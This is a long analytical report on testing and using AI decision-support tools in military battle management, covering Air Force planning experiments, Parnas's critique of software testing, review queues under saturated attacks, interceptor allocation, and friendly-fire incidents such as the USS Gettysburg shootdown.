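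In DASH 3, held in September, people and machines had to produce complete battle plans. A bomber may have several routes to its target, each with different risks and its own refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance needs. Other problems included moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship. Seven teams again built the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best scored 97 percent. The organisers saw no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce.

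### What the 97 percent measures

Ohlund explained the limits of this result in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The 97 percent figure is for the best of six companies' tools, and the Air Force has not published scores for the others. The 48 percent figure covers all the human plans. The result therefore compares the best tool with the typical human planner, although a commander buying software would presumably want the best tool.

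The winning tool also benefited from data preparation by the company behind it. Everyone received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's general aims to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The company had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something its algorithm could use. People had to remember what they had read, and under pressure they often forgot it. A headquarters could prepare its data the same way before a war, but would have to keep updating it as units moved, stocks ran down and the enemy brought out new equipment.

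The human score is probably lower than experts would achieve in their own jobs. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and gave them an hour of problems that spanned several services. Most knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified approximations of weapons data instead of the secret networks they were used to. These conditions are partly fair, because a large war would confront many people with unfamiliar problems. But the result is much stronger evidence that software can beat people at work they barely know than at work they do every day.

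Henley doesn't give the number of operators or plans. The rounded percentages could come from as few as 21 human plans and 29 machine plans. Even then, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance if the plans were independent, so the comparison itself is a bigger concern than the small sample.

The best-documented error in DASH 2 was the failure to allow for cloud, but the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers added some effects by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. The published results therefore do not show whether the tool that scored 97 percent would have avoided the DASH 2 error.

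Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force thinks an executable plan requires. If a different tool handled each step, each was right 97 percent of the time, the errors were independent, and nobody caught them, the chance of completing all 13 steps without an error would be about 67 percent (0.97^13). People would catch some mistakes, but only if they had time to check the intermediate steps. Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

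### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force began combining the three decisions from the earlier sprints. Henley describes the experiment, called MASH, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons for it, and a third added the supporting forces. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them. This was an advance because incompatible data had been a persistent problem in the earlier work.

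Captain Adam Sochia, a participant, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before and could now do five or six in that time. His comparison has the same weakness as DASH 1, because the team had gained a week's experience. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed similar gains in speed. He gave no accuracy figures. Accuracy matters more here than in a test of one tool because a mistake by the first program becomes an input to the next.

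Another DASH followed in July. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, and on ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to war than matching weapons to a fixed list of targets. The Air Force has published no speed or accuracy results from the July experiment, so the 2025 sprints remain the main source of numbers.

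### Parnas's argument and the replies to it

All these experiments took place in simulations that the Air Force wrote for itself. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explains why that could be a serious limitation. Parnas, a computer scientist with years of experience of software for military aircraft, had just resigned from a Pentagon panel on battle-management computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for shooting down nuclear missiles. Although he had no objection to defence work in general, he thought that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the battle-management software this plan would need.

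Parnas first argues that tests reveal less about software than about most other engineered products. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and infer what happens in between if a small change in load causes only a small change in strain. They can't do this with software, because a program may handle 99 objects correctly and fail on the hundredth, and it has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all. Programs become reliable mainly because people use them, find the faults and repair them. As examples, Parnas recalled programmers flying by helicopter to navy ships, and notes on debugging on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile-defence system would be used in a single war lasting perhaps 30 to 90 minutes, with no time for repairs.

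The enemy makes this worse, because programmers have to assume something about the missiles and decoys they will face, and an enemy who can change them on the day of battle will leave the software with what Parnas called "subtle but fatal errors". Nobody could predict which sensors, computers and links would survive, or how heavy the load would be. Engineers had built programs that could cope with broken parts, but Parnas had seen them succeed only under conditions that an attack violates: failures were rare, independent and familiar, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

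He also doubted that AI would help. The AI programs of his time often used rules taken from human experts, and he had seen impressive demonstrations that handled the obvious cases and left the others for future work. For missile defence, there might be no expert to copy, since he doubted anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. Machine learning has weakened this objection, but a model still needs examples to learn from, and an enemy will try to hide any decoy it is saving for the war.

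Mathematical proof was another possible way around the lack of testing. Parnas objected that the programs people had proved correct were well under 500 lines long, but programmers can now verify much larger ones. His other objection still holds. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong about what the enemy will do.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, replied to Parnas in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas based his argument on missing knowledge about the battle, not on any such law.

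The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, gave a better answer in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It concluded that the software could be built with technology that could be developed within several years, provided that designers chose a suitable structure for the whole system. It agreed that there could be no full-scale test short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles, which people trusted because each works independently of the others. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how many of a thousand would hit. The panel therefore wanted a defence made of loosely connected groups that could fight on their own, so that testers could learn something about all of them by testing a few. It estimated that tight coordination, such as making sure that two weapons never fired at the same target, improved performance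 by only about 20 percent.

The panel proposed testing the parts separately, running the actual code through very large numbers of simulated battles, and continuing to feed simulated attacks into the system after deployment. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that many small computers would not all fail at once, as a single central computer might.

This answers much of Parnas's worry about size and broken parts, but less of his worry about deception. Missiles fail independently when the cause is something like a bad valve, but a hundred battle groups running the same software share its blind spots, so a decoy that fools one may fool them all. Simulations can't easily reveal this, because their writers must first think of the decoy. The missile-defence organisation later found a gap between the testing it needed and the technology it expected to have, according to *Strategic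 Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*. The United States never built the full system, so no war tested either side's argument.

The problem is easier for today's advisory software because a person can refuse a recommendation, most wars last longer than 90 minutes, and programmers can repair a tool between battles, as Palantir did with Maven after the Minab strike. DASH depends on this kind of repair, with the developers sitting beside the users. Parnas's argument applies most strongly to the first hours against an enemy who has prepared something new, before anyone can fix the software, and a saturated attack may well come in those hours.

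### Data, institutions and unfamiliar conditions

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war, returns to Parnas and argues that AI's success in business has as much to do with institutions as with algorithms. Companies have plenty of data, many similar cases to train on, and laws that make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. War is rare and confusing, and the two sides obey no common authority. AI's success in business may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would perform in combat.

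Lindsay also objects to treating AI as a simple replacement for people. Cars needed roads, repair shops and petrol stations to replace horses, and a machine planner likewise needs people to maintain its data, agree on formats and repair its connections. The best DASH 3 tool is a good example, because its makers put so much preparation into the briefing. Lindsay expects armed forces that adopt AI to need more organisation around it, and he expects AI to work best in the more orderly parts of military life. One danger he sees is that the administration becomes too complex to manage.

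His joke that war at machine speed will always be ten years away now looks wrong, because US forces used AI in much of their targeting against Iran. The war gives more support to his underlying argument. The United States fought in conditions about as orderly as a war allows, yet the Minab error still arose from two unconnected databases, which is the sort of institutional failure he worries about.

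Some kinds of data carry over to battle better than others. Missiles obey the same physics in peace and war, so software can learn a great deal about interception from test firings. Long wars also produce their own data, but a model trained on how an enemy behaved last month may mislead its users if the enemy has noticed what the model predicts.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the basic danger with decision support is that a model will face conditions that differ from its training data, as when one trained on Houston's floods is used in Germany. Combat data are scarce, and they are skewed because they come from places where sensors happened to be working and from enemies who may have been trying to mislead their opponents. Some questions, such as what the enemy will do next, have no certain answer however much data an army collects. CSET thinks traditional intelligence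 work may be more useful for these because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the situation.

A test score can overstate how well a tool will perform in battle if the battle presents more unfamiliar problems than the test did. For example, a tool might give a workable plan for 97 percent of familiar problems but only 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the problems in an exercise were unfamiliar, it would score about 93 percent. If half of those in a battle were unfamiliar, the same software would score about 79 percent. The organisers choose the mix of problems in an exercise, but in battle much of the mix depends on the enemy, who will look for the problems the tool handles worst.

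On this account, the weapon matching in DASH 2, which is largely a physics problem, should carry over to battle better than the full plans in DASH 3. CSET also warns that organisations may rely on a tool because it seems easy to use, especially in extreme situations, when they are willing to take more risk. They would then be using it in the conditions its makers had been least able to test.

### What a convincing test would contain

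The most important addition to the tests would be an opponent who is trying to win. Officers playing the enemy should know how the tool works, see its recommendations and have several attempts at exploiting it. If it always sends the nearest interceptor, they should be allowed to draw that interceptor away with a cheap drone before the real attack. Repeating a fixed scenario can't reveal this weakness.

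The organisers should also cause failures without warning, such as cutting the link to a radar, delaying reports by several minutes or destroying the computer that joins the tools together. They should test false data separately, because it is harder to notice than a missing report. These tests should include duplicate tracks, friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed and planted intelligence that looks normal. A good tool would report less confidence as its information got worse, and testers can measure this by checking whether plans it rates as 80 percent likely to work do so about 80 percent of the time.

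The human comparison should use crews who know the job, with the same data and deadline. Some should work alone and some with the tool, in varying order. The organisers should publish the results for every tool.

Testers should score errors by the harm they would cause. Suppose two tools each produce 100 plans. The first makes three mistakes, two that each waste a flight and one that shoots down a friendly aircraft. The second makes ten mistakes, each of which wastes a flight. The first tool scores higher on viability, at 97 percent to 90. But if testers count a wasted flight as 1 and the loss of a friendly crew as 100, the first tool scores 102 for harm and the second scores 10. People will disagree about the weights, but a plain percentage also applies weights, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Testers should also count a correct answer that arrives too late as a failure.

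Showing that a disastrous error is rare takes many trials. If a tool completes a number of independent trials without recommending an attack on a friendly aircraft, its true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without such an error. Even with no such errors, the 20 or so problems in DASH 2 could only have shown that the rate was below about 14 percent. The 6,000 solutions don't change this much, because they were answers to the same problems.

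No air force can stage 3,000 large live exercises, so most of the trials would have to be simulated, as the Eastport panel proposed. A few live exercises against an opponent free to choose its own tactics could then check the simulator. Before each exercise, the testers would record how well they expected the tool to perform, then compare that forecast with the result. If the live opponent kept beating the tool in ways the simulator had not predicted, even thousands of successful simulated runs would be very weak evidence that the tool would work in battle.

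## Can people and machines together keep pace with a saturated attack?

Fast advice makes a crew faster only if the crew can also judge it quickly. In the DASH 2 experiment, two tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If a person needed, say, 10 seconds to check each solution, checking 6,000 would take 16 hours and 40 minutes. Even at one second each, checking them would take 100 minutes, longer than the tools took to produce them.

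The same limit applies when software gives the staff a short list of plans. Suppose a staff spends 16 minutes devising plans and four minutes checking them. Software that devises the plans in eight seconds cuts the total from 20 minutes to just over four. Planning is 120 times faster, but the staff reaches a decision only about five times faster, and nearly all further gains have to come from faster checking.

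Ranking the options helps a great deal. If the software puts the best ones first and the staff read only the top three for each of 20 problems, they finish in ten minutes. But they are relying on a ranking they haven't checked. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen that highlights one building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The commander can refuse the strike but sees no alternatives to compare it with.

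Staff could test the software's ranking by reading a random sample of the options it rejected. That would reveal a serious fault but probably not a subtle one. If 1 percent of the rejected options were better than the one the software ranked first, a sample of ten would include at least one of them only about 10 percent of the time.

### Queues and salvos

Tracks that need a person's decision form a queue. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each review takes 20 seconds on average, so that a crew handles three tracks a minute. If tracks arrive at random and some reviews take longer than others, the average time in minutes from a track's arrival to the end of its review is

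1 / (3 − arrivals per minute)

The average time is one minute at two arrivals a minute and ten minutes at 2.9. At three or more arrivals a minute, the backlog grows for as long as the attack continues.

The delay rises this steeply because a crew can't save up idle time. If nothing arrives for half a minute, the crew loses that capacity, and the next cluster of tracks still has to wait. At 2.9 arrivals a minute, the crew is idle about 3 percent of the time, yet on average 29 tracks are waiting or under review.

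Small changes therefore matter a lot when a crew is close to its limit. Software that halved the review time, perhaps by showing a track's history and the day's flight plans on one screen, would cut the average time at 2.9 arrivals a minute from ten minutes to about 19 seconds. A more sensitive radar could lengthen the average by adding false tracks. If it raised arrivals from 2.8 to 2.95 a minute, the average would go from five minutes to 20.

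The formula assumes that tracks arrive at the same average rate for many hours, but an attacker would rather have everything arrive at once. One crew could easily review 60 tracks spread over an hour, but if all 60 appear together, it needs 20 minutes to finish, and three crews sharing the work need 6 minutes and 40 seconds. If the missiles land after five minutes, one crew will have reviewed 15 tracks by then, and three crews 45. Four crews would finish just as the missiles land, too late to fire at the last tracks. The defender needs five crews to leave a minute for the interceptors to fly.

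### How large recent attacks have been

Attacks in the wars of 2026 often involved far more than 60 tracks. Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles at Ukraine on 13 and 14 May, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*, and the attack killed 24 people in Kyiv. Russia's defence ministry said it intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian drones on the night of 16 November. Over a ten-hour night, that would average just over two a minute, but the drones were spread across 15 Russian regions, Crimea and two seas, so no single crew faced them all.

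Iran's attacks in the Gulf were heaviest at the start. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, then 190 to 392 attacks a day over the next week. The 1 March figures may include the previous day's attacks, because *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates had already detected 137 ballistic missiles on 28 February. *Race to the Bottom*, in the newsletter Missile Matters, gives the Emirates' count as 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days, then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three. The average over the five days is 38 a day, but a defence built for that number would have been far too small for the first two days.

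Even daily totals are too coarse for the queue calculation. If the 137 missiles had arrived evenly through the day, one would have come every ten and a half minutes. They almost certainly came in waves, but the published figures don't show how many arrived in any one minute.

The Emirates' defences nevertheless stopped most of the attack. According to defence ministry figures up to 3 March, they intercepted 172 of 186 ballistic missiles and 755 of 812 drones (Reuters, 2026). Of the remaining missiles, 13 fell into the sea and one landed on Emirati territory. No independent source has verified these interception rates, but CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* describes them as consistent with what Ukraine achieves when it has enough interceptors.

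This is fairly good evidence that a well-equipped defender can keep up with a mass attack, though it can't show how much software contributed. The defenders also had help from American and Israeli aircraft, which were bombing Iran's launchers and stockpiles. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates that after a week Iran's drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and its missile launches by 90 percent.

The US Navy's fight in the Red Sea was closer to a test of speed without saturation. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired In Ongoing Red Sea Fight* reports that the navy engaged more than 400 drones and missiles from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, over 15 months, or about one a day. Janes reports that one carrier group had 770 engagements in nine months, but that count includes actions in which the group fired no weapon.

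### Matching interceptors to threats

Once a crew knows what it wants to shoot down, it has to choose which interceptor to send at which threat. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, write the total value of the threats expected to survive as

Σⱼ wⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here wⱼ is the importance of threat j, pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan sends weapon i at threat j and 0 otherwise. The best plan minimizes this total plus the cost of the weapons it uses.

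The number of possible plans grows very quickly as interceptors and threats are added. If each of ten interceptors can be sent to any of ten threats, there are ten billion ways to assign them. A computer that tests a billion plans a second could check them all in ten seconds. With 20 interceptors and 20 threats, it would need about three billion years. This assignment problem is also NP-complete, which means that no known method guarantees the best answer quickly in every large case.

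A good answer is much easier to find. The usual shortcut, which Mammadov and colleagues build on, assigns interceptors one at a time, each to the threat where it prevents the most damage. Suppose one missile would do 10 units of damage and another 4, and each interceptor works 70 percent of the time. The first interceptor goes to the larger threat, where it prevents 7 units on average. A second shot at that threat would prevent only 2.1 more, so the next interceptor goes to the smaller one and prevents 2.8. For 60 interceptors and 60 threats, this takes at most 216,000 comparisons, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

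The shortcut works well because each extra shot at a threat is worth less than the one before, but it can go wrong when weapons differ. For example, a missile might threaten 10 units of damage and a drone 6. One interceptor stops either of them 80 percent of the time, and another stops only the missile, 70 percent of the time. The shortcut sends both interceptors at the missile and prevents 9.4 units of damage on average. Sending the first at the drone and the second at the missile prevents 11.8.

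Exact methods have improved too. In *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2007) found the best plan for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly the best for 200 of each within a few seconds. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) solved problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

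Very simple rules may be enough for assigning interceptors to threats. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who fires a fixed number of interceptors in each round and learns only afterwards which threats survived. When all the threats were equally hard to hit, spreading fire evenly over those that remained was the best policy. When they differed, and the defender's firepower grew at least in proportion to the number of threats, the even spread took at most a fixed number of rounds longer than the best policy. A crew could apply that rule without a computer, so calculating who shoots at what is unlikely to be the bottleneck in a modern defence.

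### What stays slow

All of these methods take the list of threats as given. If one of the 60 tracks is a friendly jet with a broken IFF transponder, the program will assign an interceptor to it just as it does to the others. Identifying the jet may require a radio call, a check with another sensor or a flight plan from a different headquarters, and a faster computer won't shorten the wait for the pilot's reply.

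A defender can improve its chances by waiting to see whether its first shots hit before firing again. Suppose it has four interceptors for two missiles, and each interceptor works 70 percent of the time. Firing two at each missile immediately gives an 83 percent chance of stopping both. Firing one at each, checking the result and firing the remaining two at whatever survived gives a 92 percent chance, and uses about three interceptors on average instead of four. The second round takes time, so a crew that saves 20 seconds on its first decision may be able to check the result before it fires again.

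Communications also cause delays. Mammadov and colleagues assume that each unit knows only its own weapons and the targets it can see, and that every radio message may reveal its position to the enemy. They therefore designed their method to need few messages. If units can't exchange even those, two ships may fire at the same missile, or each may leave it to the other.

Interceptors are the scarcest resource. US forces used between 1,060 and 1,430 of their 2,330 Patriot interceptors in the 39 days before the April ceasefire with Iran, according to Small Wars Journal. By late July, after fighting had resumed, 759 to 827 were left, according to CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). For THAAD, a longer-range defence against ballistic missiles, the estimate was 234 to 278, down from 452. The manufacturer makes about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year, and about half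 of them go to allies.

Better software can avoid wasting shots, but it can't determine how many interceptors to hold back. Suppose a defender has 800 interceptors that each work 80 percent of the time and faces 400 missiles. Firing two at each missile lets about 16 through and uses every interceptor, while firing one at each lets about 80 through but saves 400 interceptors for later. The right choice depends on how many missiles the enemy has left and whether it will attack again tomorrow. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* warns that low stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks of this kind.

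Against drones, buying more interceptors may help more than better advice. Ukraine uses interceptor drones that cost $2,000 to $4,000, compared with about $4 million for a Patriot missile, and its officials say the drones succeed more than 60 percent of the time. Three independent attempts at 60 percent would stop 94 percent of attackers, for at most $12,000 per attacker. CSIS points out that these drones also need trained operators and software to coordinate them, so cheap interceptors give the crew more assignments to manage. No comparably cheap weapon exists against ballistic missiles.

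### Ways to gain time and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is to add reviewers. Five crews can review the 60 tracks in four minutes if they divide the work evenly. If each crew watches its own part of the sky and the whole attack comes through one part, the other four crews sit idle. If the crews share all the tracks, they must coordinate who reviews each one, and five extra seconds per track would use up the minute set aside for the interceptors.

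More staff won't help if one person has to approve every decision. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would give a single approver 3.6 seconds for each. To keep up, the commander would have to let lower-ranking officers approve attacks, who may know less about the wider situation.

Filtering instead reduces the number of tracks a crew must review. If software settles 45 of the 60 and passes on only the 15 it flags as doubtful, one crew can review those in five minutes, but nobody examines the other 45. Even if the software has a 98 percent chance of being right about each of them, and its errors are independent, there is a 60 percent chance that it gets at least one wrong. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, warns that such narrowing constrains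 human judgement even though people keep the formal authority to decide.

Officers can also approve tracks by group, for example by authorising fire at everything in a formation approaching from the north. This works well when the members of the group are alike. But if one track in 200 is friendly and the friendly aircraft are scattered at random, about 10 percent of groups of 20 will contain at least one friendly aircraft, and approving the group authorises fire at it too.

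Delegating authority in advance saves the most time. Before the battle, a commander might authorise the system to engage anything on a ballistic missile's path towards the base, but require a person's approval for anything slower. The commander can then spend hours considering the rule beforehand, instead of having to decide about each missile during the attack. But the rule reflects what the commander knew when writing it, and the battle may unfold differently.

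The risk of firing at the wrong aircraft depends on the threat. An airliner can't fly like a ballistic missile, so defenders using a rule based on speed and path should rarely confuse the two. Drones are harder to distinguish from friendly aircraft. The Gulf states and the United States used helicopters and other aircraft to shoot drones down, which put friendly crews in the same airspace as the targets, sometimes at similar speeds. A rule to fire at anything low and slow could have killed those crews.

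Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, suggests changing how much is delegated to machines during the fight, depending on tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation. People would sometimes approve each action ("in the loop"), sometimes supervise a machine that acts unless they stop it ("on the loop"), and sometimes shape its aims and thresholds ("near the loop"). This is more realistic than keeping one setting for a whole war, but the three factors can favor different settings. A sudden missile attack by a nuclear power would require both speed and close human control, and the crew would have to choose a setting when it had the least attention to spare.

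Combining the methods can save a lot of time. Suppose that 30 of the 60 tracks are plainly ballistic missiles, which a rule covers in advance. Another 15 are drones in three clear groups that take 40 seconds per group, and the last 15 are doubtful and take the usual 20 seconds each. One crew would need seven minutes, and two would need three and a half. That would be fast enough, but only because three quarters of the tracks were easy to classify. An attacker who understood the system would try to make more of them doubtful.

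### Should commanders aim for speed?

Some writers think people will soon be too slow for any of this. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that as long as a person makes the decision, the whole cycle runs at human speed. Tadross and Jonker of Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the Pentagon, call manual review "a fatal bottleneck". Their *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (2026) compares AI agents to a chess player who makes three moves for every one by the opponent.

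In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) goes furthest, predicting that AI alone will control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030 and that any force that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. His forecast depends on AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 at the latest. As evidence of the trend, he credits Maven with making targeting five times faster and the addition of Claude with a further tenfold gain.

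The war with Iran supports only part of this argument. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, but after the tenth day they settled at 300 to 500 a day. CSIS attributes the drop to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and an original target list that was probably running out. Staff had to identify and validate new targets before anyone could attack them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports Project Maven's statement that it has since accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. If so, the software can nominate targets at least ten times faster than US forces were striking them, and speeding it up further would have done little for the campaign. The chess comparison has the same weakness, because a fleet that can carry out only one move at a time gains little from choosing three.

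Others put judgement and the quality of the unit first. John Spencer, a retired US Army officer, told Military Times that cohesion matters most and that "the all-seeing eye is a myth". Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, said that a commander's picture of the situation can stop matching the real one within minutes. A faster decision based on the old picture may be worse than none. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025), a Marine Corps University article, cites as a warning Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's reliance on body counts in Vietnam, which were easy to measure but a poor guide to the war. Decision times are also easy to measure and could mislead in the same way.

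Spencer and Macaskill are most persuasive about ground combat, where someone nearby may know things that no sensor shows. A missile-defence crew has no such person to ask about an object 80 kilometres up, and if the missile will land in five minutes, cohesion can't give the crew more time. Lacey's argument is strongest in this case, where the enemy sets the deadline and the physics is well understood.

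A staff would do better to aim for a high share of decisions that are both right and in time than for speed alone. Suppose one staff takes two minutes to decide and is right 90 percent of the time, while another takes four minutes and is right 97 percent of the time. With a three-minute deadline, only the faster staff can decide in time. If the deadline is five minutes, the slower staff is better, and the faster one should use its spare time to check its decisions.

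Lacey wants officers to study war more deeply even as machines get faster, because their main contribution will be the commander's intent, a statement of what an operation must achieve, which they would give the AI beforehand. This would be delegation in advance for a whole battle. But an order to keep a strait open without widening the war doesn't settle whether to bomb a radar on the enemy's mainland that is guiding missiles at the ships, and in the battles Lacey expects, there would be no time to ask the commander.

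## How do forces with automated systems come to fire at the wrong thing?

A defender with enough interceptors and time can still fire at its own aircraft. The mistake may come from the equipment, from how the crew interprets it, or from a fault that the organisation knew about and didn't fix. The best-documented recent case involved all three.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed its jet and the other narrowly missed. The carrier's jets had just carried out the group's first strike on the Houthis, who responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected. The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation a year later.

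TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes Gettysburg as the first ship of its class to go through a deep modernisation that included its air-defence equipment. The ship was in charge of air and missile defence for the whole group. It relied on three systems to tell friends from enemies: IFF, a radio network called Link 16 over which ships and aircraft report their positions, and a system that pools radar measurements from several ships. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, says in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an analysis of the investigation, that all three had known problems when the ship deployed.

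The identification friend or foe (IFF) system was the worst of USS Gettysburg's faulty systems. In the week before the shooting, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven IFF faults a day, when there should have been none. The IFF failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew reset it each time without telling the strike group, whose standing orders required every US ship to have working IFF. The Link 16 data link had also been down for about three hours that evening. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF display sometimes showed stale returns, and the system sometimes failed to match a reply to the right radar track.

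While the jets were on their way back, a new watch took over in the cruiser's operations room. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, so the Super Hornets appeared to them as unknown contacts. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They had little to check this against, because their copy of the night's plan was a couple of printed slides that left out the defensive fighters and the zones where ships and fighters would both engage targets. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, Gettysburg's commander, Captain Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.

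The radar picture was also less complete than usual. Because its helicopter was about to land, Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The operators therefore probably had less data on the jets' earlier path.

In Shukla's timeline, the ship's crew detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 GMT. The captain and two officers took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. About a minute later the crew announced over the radio that they were engaging and fired a missile in self-defence, then fired a second about 40 seconds later. The lead jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, which is slow for a cruise missile, and its two aviators had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. They saw the launch, assumed the missile was for a drone, and ejected when it turned towards them. The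 crew of the trailing jet saw the explosion, lit their afterburners and watched the second missile burn out and pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group first learned something was wrong from its lawyer, who noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, and TWZ adds that calls to stop were ignored or unheard. Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

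The group worked by "command by negation", meaning a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. The radio announcement gave others a chance to object, and nobody did. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. That does seem to have been the admiral's duty, but it would have meant hearing of the first shot, recognising the mistake and getting an order through in about 40 seconds. Command by negation is a weak safeguard in a fight this fast unless the person entitled to object is already watching the same track and has better information about it.

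The investigators called the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that watch crews across the group had enough information and time to prevent it. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they think something is wrong. It doesn't mention the equipment. Yet the Navy has since spent more than $55 million on fixing deficiencies in Aegis, and an officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up across the fleet.

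That last admission is awkward for the Navy, but it supports the emphasis on people. More than 30 US warships had fought in the region, so if the IFF problem was as widespread as the officer said, it can't by itself explain why Gettysburg fired on its own side. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier whose aircraft it was defending. This doesn't excuse leaving the fault in place. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's ability to share data, and Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up.

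The attack, about a dozen threats over five hours, was far from saturation. In Shukla's timeline, the radar aircraft reported three possible cruise missiles at 18:21 and eight more threats by about 20:00. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official who said that the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones. The crew was tired, expected missiles and had a poor picture of the sky, and those conditions were enough to lead it to shoot down a friendly jet.

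### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026 (still 1 March in Washington). US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six aviators ejected and survived.

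The phrase "air defences" suggested missiles fired from the ground, but the next day Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the case suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles. A former US fighter pilot thought the survival of all six aviators pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. He was puzzled because a pilot who gets no friendly IFF reply is supposed to identify the aircraft by sight, and an F-15E is hard to mistake for any Iranian aircraft.

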